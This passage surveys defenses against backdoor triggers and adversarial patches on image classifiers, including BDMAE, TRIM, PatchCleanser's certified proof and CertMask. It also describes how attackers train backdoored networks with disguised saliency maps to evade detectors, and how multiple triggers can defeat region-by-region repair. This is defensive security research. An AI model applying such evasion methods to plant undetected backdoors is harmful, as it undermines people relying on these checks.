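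When the trigger covered a quarter of the image, Februus still blocked the attack, but recovered accuracy fell to 80.6% because the inpainting had too much to replace. A backdoor that responded to the trigger only on the faces of 50 chosen people was harder to stop, and the attack still succeeded 15.2% of the time after the repair.

### Februus on other networks

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, reran Februus while testing their own defense. They found Grad-CAM unsuited to deeper networks and replaced it with two newer variants, XGradCAM and GradCAM++. They also searched each network for the best layer to read. The table gives recovered accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

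| Network | XGradCAM | GradCAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Small network of the kind used in the original tests | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| ResNet18 | 83.9 | 88.4 |
| VGG16 | 45.7 | 77.5 |

The threshold mattered even more than the network. When the trigger was a white 2 × 2 square on German traffic signs, raising the GradCAM++ threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 increased clean accuracy from 45.0% to 83.6% but cut recovered accuracy from 91.5% to 22.4%. The best setting also varied between attacks, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of choosing a good one.

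In their rerun, Sun and colleagues used triggers of at most 3 × 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, while the flower in the original experiment measured 8 × 8. A coarse saliency map probably locates a larger trigger more reliably. But they also gave Februus an advantage by picking the threshold that worked best on each attack, which a real defender couldn't do. The original results look sound for the networks and triggers tested, but they don't seem to carry over to others without a good deal of adjustment.

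### Hiding three quarters of the image

A defender who can only send queries, for example to a company's online classifier, cannot use Grad-CAM. They might instead slide a block over the image and check whether the label changes. But they may have to try many positions, sizes and shapes, and an irregular trigger may still work when the block covers only part of it.

Sun and colleagues built BDMAE around a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a whole picture from a small part of it. BDMAE resizes the image to 224 × 224 pixels and divides it into a 14 × 14 grid of cells, each 16 pixels wide. It hides a random 75% of the cells (147 of 196), and the autoencoder repaints them. The repainted picture usually still shows the same object, because the visible quarter gives enough context. The autoencoder is unlikely to paint a hidden trigger back in, because nothing in the surroundings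 suggests it.

BDMAE does this 25 times, in five rounds of five masks, and gives every cell two scores. For the image score, it combines the five repainted pictures in each round into one that contains no original pixels, and compares this with the original by structural similarity:

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂))

Here u and v are matching windows from the two pictures, μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² its variance, and σᵤᵥ the covariance between the windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows have a similarity of 1. The image score is 1 minus the similarity, averaged over the five rounds, so it is high where the autoencoder's reconstruction differs from the original.

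The label score ignores how the picture looks:

label score = (number of masks that hid the cell and changed the label) / 25

Random masking makes this score noisy. Suppose a trigger fits in one cell and the label changes exactly when a mask hides it. The trigger's cell then has an expected score of 0.75, but a harmless cell still has one of about 0.56, because the masks that hide the trigger also hide most of the other cells. If the trigger spans four cells and works unless all four are hidden, the expected scores drop to about 0.32 for a trigger cell and 0.24 for a harmless one, which are harder to tell apart.

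The image score is better at finding large triggers, and the label score is better at finding small ones. On CIFAR-10 with a single colored pixel as the trigger, BDMAE recovered 73.4% of images using the image score alone, 91.0% using the label score alone, and 90.7% using both.

### Sharpening the scores

A patch trigger usually occupies neighboring cells, and BDMAE uses this to separate it from the noise. It sets aside the most suspicious cells and repeatedly divides them into two halves. The first half starts with the highest-scoring cell. BDMAE then keeps adding the cell with the largest value of

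(score + 0.5 if the cell touches one already chosen) × a random number between 0 and 1

The bonus of 0.5 tends to make the chosen cells form a connected patch, and the random number varies the patch between attempts. BDMAE repaints the chosen half and queries the classifier. If the label changes, it raises the scores of the repainted cells by 0.05 and lowers those of the other half by the same amount. If the label stays the same, it does the reverse. After ten attempts, a cell that was always in the half responsible for the label has gained 0.5.

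BDMAE averages the two refined scores and repaints the cells whose average exceeds a threshold. To avoid relying on a single value, it uses five thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 and blends the resulting pictures. If more than a quarter of the cells exceed the lowest threshold, it raises all five, because it assumes that a trigger doesn't dominate the image. The classifier's label for the blended picture is the final answer. The procedure takes nearly 50 queries per image.

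### What BDMAE achieved

Sun and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images in each experiment. The triggers were white or colored squares up to 3 × 3 pixels and, on the larger images, 15 × 15 pixel icons. They used the same settings for every dataset: CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs in GTSRB, the faces of 170 people from VGGFace2, and three ImageNet subsets with 10, 50 and 100 classes. These are the percentages for the larger of their two autoencoders.

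| | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, BDMAE | Recovered accuracy, BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| GTSRB | 98.5 | 98.4 | 96.0 |
| VGGFace2 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 89.5 | 83.9 | 83.7 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 84.0 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 82.3 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Without a defense, the attack success rate was between 89% and 100%. BDMAE reduced it to 3.9% on the ten ImageNet classes, 2.2% on faces, and about 1% or less on the other datasets.

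Repairing only the suspicious cells seems to be important. Sun and colleagues also tried DiffPure, which regenerates the whole image with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise. It left an attack success rate of about 16% on CIFAR-10 and sometimes altered the facial features that a face classifier relies on. Blurring took less computation but worked no better, since a blur strong enough to disable many triggers lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 63.6%.

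BDMAE had mixed results against three harder attacks. It defended well against checkerboards in all four corners of traffic signs, but a backdoor with a different colored curve on every image still succeeded 13.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 27.4% of the time on traffic signs. For a patch of faint noise in the corner of ImageNet pictures, the success rate fell from 68.4% to 14.3%.

### Repainting one region at a time

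*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which also needs only queries. TRIM uses Segment Anything, the outlining program in PAD, to divide the image into regions such as letters, poles and stickers, instead of hiding random cells. It ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, because such a region is probably the main object or the background.

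TRIM then repaints each remaining region separately, queries the classifier, and flags the region if the label changes. Finally, it repaints all the flagged regions together in the original image. It repaints regions by averaging nearby pixels in small images and by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can produce a plausible replacement, in large ones.

In one example, a sticker made a classifier label a stop sign as "turn left". TRIM removed each letter on the sign and the top and bottom of the pole, one at a time, and the label stayed the same. When it removed the sticker, the label returned to "stop".

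To save time, TRIM stores a numerical description of each region it tests and the verdict. If a later region has a very similar description, TRIM reuses the verdict. After 1,000 images, it had to repaint only 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10, a different set of ten ImageNet classes from the one used to test BDMAE. But if removing a harmless object once changes a label, TRIM will also remove similar objects from later pictures without checking them. This may be why clean accuracy fell from 73.1% to 24.9% when the researchers lowered the required similarity from 0.95 to 0.80.

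The main tests used a ResNet-50 classifier, a training set with 10% of its images poisoned, and 3 × 3 pixel triggers. Each cell gives the percentage without a defense, then with TRIM.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | ImageNet-10: clean accuracy | ImageNet-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 91.3 → 87.2 | 97.2 → 3.3 | 85.1 → 78.7 | 96.0 → 6.0 |
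| Patch blended into the image | 91.0 → 87.9 | 100.0 → 6.1 | 83.3 → 77.1 | 100.0 → 6.1 |
| Imitation of a physical sticker | 93.7 → 84.5 | 100.0 → 4.7 | 79.8 → 78.4 | 88.6 → 5.2 |
| Correctly labeled poison | 92.0 → 82.5 | 99.0 → 1.2 | 75.2 → 71.5 | 97.2 → 2.1 |
| Trigger that varies between images | 91.4 → 87.0 | 93.5 → 3.6 | 84.6 → 78.4 | 10.5 → 5.9 |

Even without a defense, the last attack succeeded only 10.5% of the time on ImageNet-10, which is about chance for ten classes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy include this attack when they report that TRIM lowered the average success rate from 78.5% to 5.1%. Without it, the reduction is larger, from 95.5% to 4.8%.

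Their tables don't give recovered accuracy, the share of attacked images that end up with the right label. One result for untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as a success, is also puzzling. TRIM lowered the success rate of a plain patch on CIFAR-10 to 2.3%, which implies that the classifier labeled 97.7% of attacked images correctly, yet its accuracy on clean images with TRIM running was only 76.2%. Perhaps the researchers counted only some of the images, but they don't explain this.

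The running time on large images is unclear too. One table lists about 7 seconds of repainting for an ImageNet-10 picture with some 50 regions, while another gives 5.9 seconds for a single use of Stable Diffusion. Either is too slow for a moving car. TRIM can run much faster with simpler components, but the paper doesn't report that version's accuracy on large images.

### When the object itself decides the label

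Covering the trigger in an attacked image changes the model's label, but so does covering the fish in a clean photograph of a fish. A label change therefore shows only that the covered region matters to the model's prediction, not that anyone tampered with it.

This probably explains most of BDMAE's losses on ImageNet. With 100 classes, clean accuracy fell by nearly 13 points, and it fell just as much when the model had no backdoor. Sun and colleagues describe the effect on clean models as minimal, which is true of their small images but not of the ImageNet ones. Recovered accuracy was higher than clean accuracy. A trigger keeps the label the same until something covers the trigger, so the label score concentrates there. In a clean picture, the highest-scoring cells are likely to be on the object.

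The image score adds to the problem because the autoencoder can't reproduce all the detail of a large photograph, so its output also differs from the original in harmless areas. With an icon as the trigger and 100 classes, the label score alone gave a clean accuracy of 73.2% and a recovered accuracy of 76.3%. Using both scores lowered these to 69.4% and 71.4%.

TRIM ignores regions above a set size, and its results depend heavily on that limit. In a test with a 24 × 24 pixel trigger on some of the ImageNet-10 images, clean accuracy was 79.1% without a defense. With TRIM, it was 78.5% at a limit of 15% of the image, 62.0% at 35%, and 37.4% at 75%. Raising the limit also increased the attack success rate, from 3.6% to 12.4%. The standard limit of 25% worked well in the main tests, but it can't protect an object that fills only a tenth of the image, and TRIM would ignore a trigger that covers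 more than a quarter of it.

### Triggers with no clear location

When a trigger spreads over the whole image, no single region is responsible for the label, and repainting everything would destroy the picture. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest transforming the whole image before running BDMAE, but they leave that for future work. TRIM's results on blended triggers don't show whether it can handle whole-image triggers, because those blended triggers were apparently small patches too.

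Saliency maps have the same difficulty. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) compared Grad-CAM maps at four layers of a ResNet-18 and found similar patterns with and without its very subtle triggers. In the face-forgery experiments, triggers that looked like natural features produced bright areas on the mouth or across the whole face, which a detector without a backdoor might also use. A defense that removed those areas would also remove evidence of forgery.

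A trigger can also have a clear location but a different appearance in every image. Abbasi and colleagues warn that such triggers can get around defenses that inspect images at test time. BDMAE's results on colored curves support this, and so do TRIM's, where the attack still succeeds 16.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. TRIM's stored verdicts help little here because the next trigger will look different.

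### Training a model to hide its trigger

Februus relies on a saliency map computed from a model that the attacker may have trained. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) showed how to train a network so that a trigger changes its saliency maps. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, made a trigger change the label and the map together. They started with a well-trained network and continued its training with the loss

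(1 − λ) · L(F(x), y) + λ · d(h(x), r)

where h(x) is the saliency map that the network produces, r is the map that the attacker wants, d measures the difference between them, and λ sets the balance. On clean images, y is the true label and r is the original network's map, so nothing looks unusual. On images with the trigger, y is the target label and r can be anything the attacker likes, including the map that the original network would have produced.

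Training on this loss requires differentiating the saliency map, which already contains a derivative. The usual activation function in these networks consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero and gives the optimizer no useful gradient. Noppel and colleagues replaced it with a smooth curve during training and put the original function back afterward.

Noppel and colleagues used a 4 × 4 pixel square as the trigger on CIFAR-10 images. In one experiment, they trained the network so that its Grad-CAM map showed the same meaningless blotches whenever the trigger appeared. The map matched the intended blotches almost perfectly, the attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy was at most 0.3 points below the original 91.9%. Februus would remove whatever area such a map highlighted, so it could leave the trigger in place. Noppel and colleagues also report that an attacker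 can use disguised maps to evade backdoor detectors that rely on Grad-CAM or similar maps.

Doan and colleagues had anticipated this kind of attack and argued that it is self-defeating. They trained backdoored networks on Belgian traffic signs with a penalty on the size of the Grad-CAM map for images with the trigger. A weak penalty had little effect on Februus. A strong one lowered clean accuracy and attack success, and the network's average confidence fell below 20%, which could alert a defender. They saw similar trends when they trained the network to produce maps that avoided the trigger or looked random.

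The later result is hard to reconcile with this, since that attacker lost almost nothing by making the maps look random. The two teams used different networks and images, so the trade-off may be real in some settings. But a failed attack shows only that one way of training didn't work, and the more careful training by Noppel and colleagues did. Februus therefore looks less resistant to such attacks than it did in its own tests.

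BDMAE and TRIM are better defenses against forged saliency maps, although neither was presented as one, because they don't use saliency maps. If a single patch is the only reason for the wrong label, covering it must change the label, whatever the network's gradients are.

An attacker can still use several patches that are each enough to activate the backdoor. Suppose a stop sign carries two such Post-its. When TRIM repaints either one alone, the other keeps the label at "speed limit", so TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a strong trigger hides a weaker one. TRIM did reduce the success rate of an attack with two triggers from 91.6% to 3.5%, but they don't say whether each trigger was sufficient alone. A stored verdict would help if TRIM had already tested the same Post-it by itself.

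BDMAE is less exposed, because a mask that hides three quarters of the cells will cover two small Post-its at once about 56% of the time. It would cover all of sixteen Post-its only about 1% of the time, so BDMAE would then have to rely on its image score. However, sixteen Post-its on a stop sign would also attract attention. Neither paper tests an attack designed to evade its own defense.

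## How does PatchCleanser prove its answer without finding the patch?

PatchCleanser covers one area of the image after another, in a pattern guaranteed to hide the whole patch at least once, and then chooses among the resulting labels. It doesn't need to locate the patch, whereas BDMAE and TRIM must choose which part of an image to repaint and leave the trigger in view if they choose wrongly. Xiang and colleagues proved that on certain images PatchCleanser always produces the right label, whatever the patch contains and wherever it sits.

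The proof is short and uses no facts about neural networks. Most of the difficulty is in its conditions, which concern the patch's size and the classifier's ability to recognize a partly covered object.

### Masks with no gaps

The patch region set contains every region the attacker might use. A 32 × 32 pixel patch can start at any of 193 horizontal and 193 vertical positions in a 224 × 224 image, so the set contains 37,249 regions. As before, an array r describes each region, with 0 inside it and 1 elsewhere.

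A mask has the same form. Write M for an array that is 0 where the mask hides the image and 1 elsewhere, so that x ⊙ M is the masked image. A set of masks is a covering mask set if, for every region r in the patch region set, it contains at least one mask M with

M(i, j) ≤ r(i, j) at every pixel (i, j)

Because both arrays contain only 0s and 1s, this means M is 0 wherever r is 0, so the mask hides the entire patch.

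A separate mask for each region would satisfy the definition, but the classifier would have to run 37,249 times. Xiang and colleagues use fewer, larger masks that overlap. Take a single row of n pixels, a patch p pixels wide (p is now a width, not the attacker's content), and a budget of k masks. The stride s is the distance between the starts of neighboring masks, and m is the width of each mask:

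s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉

m = p + s − 1

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The patch can start at n − p + 1 different pixels, and the first line divides these among the k masks, s to each. The second line makes each mask just wide enough to hide a patch that starts at any of its s pixels. A mask that starts at pixel 0 hides every patch that starts at pixels 0 to s − 1, and the next mask, which starts at pixel s, hides a patch that starts there. The last mask ends at the last pixel of the row.

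For a real image, PatchCleanser applies the rule to rows and columns separately. With a 32-pixel patch and six masks in each direction, the stride is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide. That makes 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image. With only two masks in each direction, the classifier runs far less often, but each mask is 128 pixels wide and hides about a third of the image.

### Two rounds of masking

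At least one mask in the set covers the whole patch, and the classifier will probably label that masked image correctly, but the defender doesn't know which mask it is. The other masks, which are usually far more numerous, leave some or all of the patch visible, so the attacker may control the labels of those masked images. A simple majority vote would therefore often favor the attacker.

PatchCleanser uses a procedure called double masking, which can end in three ways:

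1. It applies each mask to the image in turn. If the classifier gives the same label every time, PatchCleanser returns that label.
2. If the labels differ, it notes the most common one and examines every mask that led to a different label. It leaves this dissenting mask in place and adds each mask from the set as a second mask, one at a time. If all the doubly masked images receive the same label, PatchCleanser returns it.
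3. If no dissenting label passes this test, PatchCleanser returns the most common label from the first round.

The second round adds further masks to test whether the dissenting mask has removed the patch. If it has, each second mask hides only a little more of an ordinary picture, so the label should stay the same. If the patch is still there, one of the second masks will remove it, and the label should change.

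One of the second masks is always the dissenting mask itself, and applying it again leaves the image and its predicted label unchanged. If all the second-round predictions agree, they must therefore agree on the dissenting label.

### An example with 12 pixels

Suppose an image is a single row of 12 pixels, the patch is 2 pixels wide, and the budget is 4 masks. Then the stride is s = ⌈11/4⌉ = 3 and the mask width is m = 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The masks hide pixels 0–3, 3–6, 6–9 and 8–11, so at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is.

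The image shows a dog, and the attacker has put a patch on pixels 0–1 that makes the classifier label it "cat". Only the first mask hides the patch, so the first round gives dog, cat, cat, cat. Because the first mask's label differs from the majority, PatchCleanser keeps pixels 0–3 covered and tries all four second masks. If each of them gives "dog", it returns "dog".

Now suppose the classifier is a little less reliable and outputs "fox" when both pixels 0–3 and pixels 6–9 are covered. The second round is no longer unanimous, so PatchCleanser rejects "dog". It has no other dissenting label to check, so it returns "cat" by default, and the attack succeeds because the classifier mislabeled one picture in which the patch was hidden.

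But the default is sometimes right. For example, a patch on pixels 10–11 of a cat picture might fool the classifier into answering "dog" only when pixels 0–3 are covered. The first round again gives dog, cat, cat, cat. Here the dissenting label is the attacker's, and the second mask over pixels 8–11 reveals this by covering the patch. The table shows the second round in all three cases, with pixels 0–3 covered throughout.

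| Second mask | Dog, patch on 0–1 | Dog, patch on 0–1, one stray label | Cat, patch on 10–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | dog | dog | dog |
| 3–6 | dog | dog | dog |
| 6–9 | dog | fox | dog |
| 8–11 | dog | dog | cat |
| PatchCleanser returns | dog | cat | cat |

### The proof

PatchCleanser's guarantee depends on a property called two-mask correctness. A classifier F has it for a clean image x with true label y if

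F(x ⊙ M₁ ⊙ M₂) = y

for every pair of masks M₁ and M₂ in the set. The two may be the same mask, so the classifier must also be right under every single mask.

PatchCleanser proves that if the masks form a covering mask set and F has two-mask correctness for x, then double masking returns y for every attacked version of x that the patch region set allows.

The proof relies on one simple fact. Write q for the attacker's content, so that the attacked image is x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ q. If M hides the patch, then M is 0 wherever 1 − r is 1, so M wipes out the second term and leaves

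x′ ⊙ M = x ⊙ M

The masked attacked image and the masked clean image are identical, so any classifier must give them the same label. We still need to check that double masking can't return a wrong label at any of its three exits.

**If the first round is unanimous**, the shared label must be y. Some mask M hides the patch, so the classifier's input under that mask is x ⊙ M. The classifier labels this input y because two-mask correctness also covers single masks, and the labels under all the other masks agree with it.

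Suppose a dissenting mask leads to a wrong label. PatchCleanser confirms that label only if the classifier gives it under every second mask. One of those masks hides the patch, leaving a clean image under two masks, which the classifier correctly labels y. PatchCleanser therefore can't confirm the wrong label.

When PatchCleanser defaults to the most common label from the first round, that label is correct. If it were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would be in the minority, because it gives the correct label, y. Adding any second mask to it produces a clean image under two masks, which the classifier labels y. PatchCleanser would therefore have confirmed y and returned it at the second exit, before reaching the default.

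The proof doesn't depend on the attacker's content q, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the defense. It also doesn't depend on the order in which PatchCleanser examines the dissenting masks, or on how F was trained. The independence from training becomes important for models with backdoors.

To certify an image, the defender only has to run the classifier on clean, masked copies of it. With 36 masks, the defender checks 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks. These 666 predictions determine whether the image is certified against a patch at any of the 37,249 positions, whatever the patch contains. In the example above, the stray "fox" would have appeared in this check, because it came from a picture in which the patch was already hidden. The image would therefore have failed the check, and the theorem would not have covered it.

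Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. An image fails the check if the classifier errs under one pair of masks, but there may be no patch that exploits the error. Xiang and colleagues illustrated this on 1,000 ImageNet images. PatchCleanser labeled 77.2% of them correctly under an attack that tried one random position for the patch, and 69.9% under a stronger one that tried ten positions and took twice as many optimization steps at each. Without a defense, the stronger attack left no image correctly labeled. PatchCleanser had certified 63.6% of the images. A still stronger attack might lower accuracy below 69.9%, but none with a patch of the permitted size can push it below 63.6%.

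### When the patch doesn't fit the assumptions

The guarantee holds only for patches in the patch region set. In the 12-pixel example, a patch on pixels 2–4 is one pixel too wide. Pixel 4 stays visible under the mask over pixels 0–3, and pixel 2 stays visible under the mask over pixels 3–6. No mask removes the whole patch, so the proof fails at its first step.

A defender who doesn't know the patch's exact size can overestimate it. Xiang and colleagues found that larger estimates barely changed clean accuracy on ImageNet but gradually lowered certified robust accuracy. They still certified 46.1% of images against a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image.

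The shape of the patch also matters. A long thin strip can have the same area as a small square but not fit inside any of the square masks. To handle any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues chose six shapes, from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels, showed that every permitted rectangle fits inside at least one of them, and built masks for all six. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified robust accuracy was 49.8% against these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against squares alone.

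To defend against several patches, each mask must cover several separate areas. For two patches, the set must contain pairs of masks, and the classifier must be right under any two pairs, which is up to four masks in total. Certified robust accuracy was 45.8% for two squares that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% for one square that covered 2%. Eykholt and colleagues placed black and white stickers on several separate parts of a stop sign, so a certificate against one small square wouldn't apply to those stickers.

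No such defense can protect an image if the patch can cover the whole object, because the classifier then has nothing left to recognize. Xiang and colleagues generally certified more images with large objects than with small ones, but the results also varied widely by class. They certified every test image of a hamster but only 4% of those labeled "screen".

### What it achieved in 2022, and at what cost

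PatchCleanser's best ImageNet results came from a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into blocks and learns which blocks to compare. Xiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that, with the defense, this network had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified robust accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy without the defense was 84.8%.

This was a large improvement over PatchGuard, the best earlier certified defense, which had reached 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified robust accuracy against the same patch. PatchGuard relied on networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture. That limits how many features a patch can corrupt, but it also limits the network's accuracy. PatchCleanser works on the picture itself, so it can use whatever classifier is most accurate.

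This took a lot of computing time. A prediction averaged 672.4 milliseconds, about 40 times the undefended network's 16.7 milliseconds. The 36 first-round predictions alone would take about 600 milliseconds, so most images evidently needed little or no second round. With only four masks, the time fell to 78.8 milliseconds and clean accuracy was still 82.7%, but certified robust accuracy dropped to 44.3% because the masks were so large.

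In the worst case, when nearly every mask produces a label other than the most common one, double masking needs almost 1,300 predictions. Xiang and colleagues also described a faster version called challenger masking. It applies two masks together, the current candidate and a challenger that led to a different label. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger becomes the new candidate. Otherwise, the challenger is discarded. This continues until only one label remains.

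A mask that hides the patch can't lose such a contest, since the doubly masked image is clean and two-mask correctness guarantees the true label. The same 666 checks therefore certify the faster version, which needs at most 71 predictions but has lower clean accuracy. Double masking accepts a minority label only if the prediction stays the same whichever second mask is added, whereas in challenger masking that label may need to win only one contest.

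### Training on masked images

Two-mask correctness is a property of the classifier, so better training can produce more certificates without any change to the proof. Xiang and colleagues used Cutout, which blanks out parts of the training pictures. They placed two 128 × 128 pixel squares at random on each 224 × 224 picture, so that the network learned to recognize objects from what remained.

The table compares networks with and without this training. The patch covers 2% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other datasets. SVHN contains photos of house numbers taken from the street.

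| | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, Cutout | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet | 81.1 | 81.6 | 41.6 | 53.0 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 83.6 | 83.9 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 94.3 | 97.8 | 39.4 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.9 | 98.7 | 77.5 | 89.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 96.6 | 96.9 | 0.9 | 65.3 |
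| SVHN, vision transformer | 96.3 | 97.8 | 18.4 | 71.7 |

The most striking results are on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. With a ResNet trained without Cutout, PatchCleanser could certify almost no images, even though the model's clean accuracy was 96.6%. A mask can easily make an 8 look like a 3, and one such error in the 666 checks is enough to prevent certification.

PatchCleanser runs on any image classifier and its theorem is true for all of them, but these results show that it may certify very few images unless the classifier has been trained to cope with masks. A user who receives a finished model can measure how many labeled images it certifies, but can't increase that number without further training.

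The smaller gain for the vision transformer on ImageNet suggests that some networks tolerate missing areas well from the start. Xiang and colleagues also attribute the modest gain partly to how hard ImageNet is to train on.

### Masking inside the network

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the entire network again for every mask. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of this repetition by moving the masks from the picture to a point inside the network. The first part of the network runs once and produces a grid of features. Double masking then hides parts of the grid, and only the rest of the network runs again for each mask.

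In an ordinary vision transformer this would fail, because each feature can draw on the whole picture and a small patch could corrupt the entire grid. PatchCURE therefore restricts the first part of the network, as PatchGuard did, so that each feature depends on only a limited area known as its receptive field. If the receptive field is f pixels wide and those of neighboring features are d pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most

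⌈(p + f − 1)/d⌉

features in a row. For example, a 32-pixel patch would affect at most 8 features if f = 33 and d = 8. The defender treats these features as the patch and chooses masks large enough to hide them. The earlier theorem then applies with the grid in place of the picture, since a mask that hides all the corrupted features again makes the attacked and clean versions identical.

The designer can choose where to split the network. The table gives some results on ImageNet, again for a square patch covering 2% of the image. The transformer has 12 attention layers, which compare blocks of the image.

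| | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 83.7 | 0 | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 12 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 6 | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |

At its fastest, PatchCURE runs almost as fast as an undefended network and about 90 times as fast as PatchCleanser. At that speed, its clean accuracy is about 4 points lower than PatchCleanser's, and its certified robust accuracy is about 17 points lower. PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower in this comparison than in 2022 because the network used then was trained on extra images.

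The receptive fields in both PatchCURE rows are strips 32 pixels wide that run the full length of the image. These strips give each feature plenty of context, but they also allow a small patch to corrupt a long line of features. When Xiang and colleagues used 32 × 32 pixel squares and put the masks before the first layer, certified robust accuracy rose to 61.6%, at 2 images per second. So PatchCURE offers a range of compromises between robustness and speed, and its most robust version is about as slow as PatchCleanser.

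PatchCURE also lacks one of PatchCleanser's main advantages, which is that users can add the defense to a classifier bought from someone else. PatchCURE's restricted first part requires a modified network and new training with random masks on the grid.

### Images with several labels

PatchCleanser assumes that each picture has one correct label, but a street scene may contain a car, a bicycle and three pedestrians. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends the method to classifiers that list every class of object in a picture. It treats the list as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each class, and runs PatchCleanser's procedure on each. The extra classes add little computing time because the classifier produces all the answers for a masked image at once.

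Certifying the whole list would be very hard, because every class would have to be certified. PatchDEMUX instead counts the answers that the attacker can't change. Suppose a picture contains a car and a person but no dog, and PatchCleanser can certify the answers for the car and the dog but not the person. Then, under any permitted attack, the defense reports at least one object correctly, misses at most one and reports none that are absent. Its precision, the share of reported objects that are really there, is guaranteed to be 100%, and its recall, the share of real objects that it reports, is guaranteed to be at least 50%.

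This count is based on the worst case for all uncertified classes at once. An attacker with a single patch may be unable to cause that, because the patch might have to be in one place to hide the person and in another to add a false bicycle label. Jacob and colleagues developed a second certification method that accounts for the vulnerable patch positions for each class and gives tighter bounds.

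On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, an undefended classifier had an average precision of 91.1 on clean pictures. PatchDEMUX scored 85.3 on clean pictures, and its certified score was 44.9. On the simpler Pascal VOC pictures, the corresponding figures were 96.1, 92.6 and 56.0. PatchDEMUX lowered clean performance more than PatchCleanser did on ImageNet, and its certified scores were roughly half its clean scores.

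### Can one round be enough?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims a stronger certificate than PatchCleanser with a single round of masks. It arranges the masks so that c of them, rather than just one, completely hide any possible patch. In the main experiments, c was 6. If all the masked images get the same label, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, if one label appears exactly c times, it returns that one. If none does, it returns the most common label.

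The reasoning is that the c masks that hide the patch will produce the true label, while the attacker controls the results from the rest. For a 2% patch on ImageNet, using the same kind of vision transformer as PatchCleanser, Lyu and colleagues report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified robust accuracy. Their certified accuracy would be 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's.

The published proof doesn't support this figure. Its four theorems concern mask placement, such as how many masks it takes to hide every patch c times, and none shows that the voting rule returns the right label.

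The rule is safe only if, whenever the labels differ, the true label appears exactly c times and no wrong label does. This requires every mask that leaves any part of the patch visible to produce a wrong label, but an attacker has no reason to design a patch that behaves this way. The coverage theorems don't support the exact count either, since they guarantee that at least c masks hide each patch, not exactly c.

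The 12-pixel cat picture shows how CertMask's rule can fail. Exactly one mask hides the patch on pixels 10–11, so c = 1. The first round gives dog, cat, cat, cat, and CertMask's rule returns "dog" because it appears exactly once. This can happen even when the classifier is right about the clean cat picture under every mask and every pair of masks, in which case PatchCleanser returns "cat".

Raising c to 6 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the six masks that hide a patch all give "dog", the true label, and a seventh mask also gives "dog" because it covers enough of the patch to disable it. If all the other masks give "cat", no label appears exactly six times and CertMask returns "cat". This could easily happen by accident, because the masks shift by only a few pixels at a time and many of them hide nearly all of the patch.

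A better way of counting the labels wouldn't help. The dog picture with a patch on pixels 0–1 and the cat picture with a patch on pixels 10–11 produced the same four labels in the same order, so any rule that uses only those labels must give both pictures the same answer and be wrong about one of them. PatchCleanser can tell them apart because it also classifies a version of the picture with both suspected places covered.

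A simple majority vote would always return the true label if more than half of the masks hid any given patch, but each mask would then have to cover more than half of the picture. For a 2% patch, CertMask's masks are 48 pixels wide and cover less than 5% of the picture.

### What CertMask's figures may measure

Lyu and colleagues don't explicitly describe the check behind their certified robust accuracy, but their results for the vision transformer on ImageNet with a 3% patch offer some clues.

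| | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One mask hides each patch | 82.0 | 78.6 |
| Six identical copies of those masks | 82.0 | 78.6 |
| Six masks in different positions | 84.5 | 74.0 |

Copying a mask adds no new information, and the first two rows are identical. Adding masks in new positions lowers the certified figure. Both results would be expected if the check only required the classifier to be right under every single mask, since each new position adds another chance to fail.

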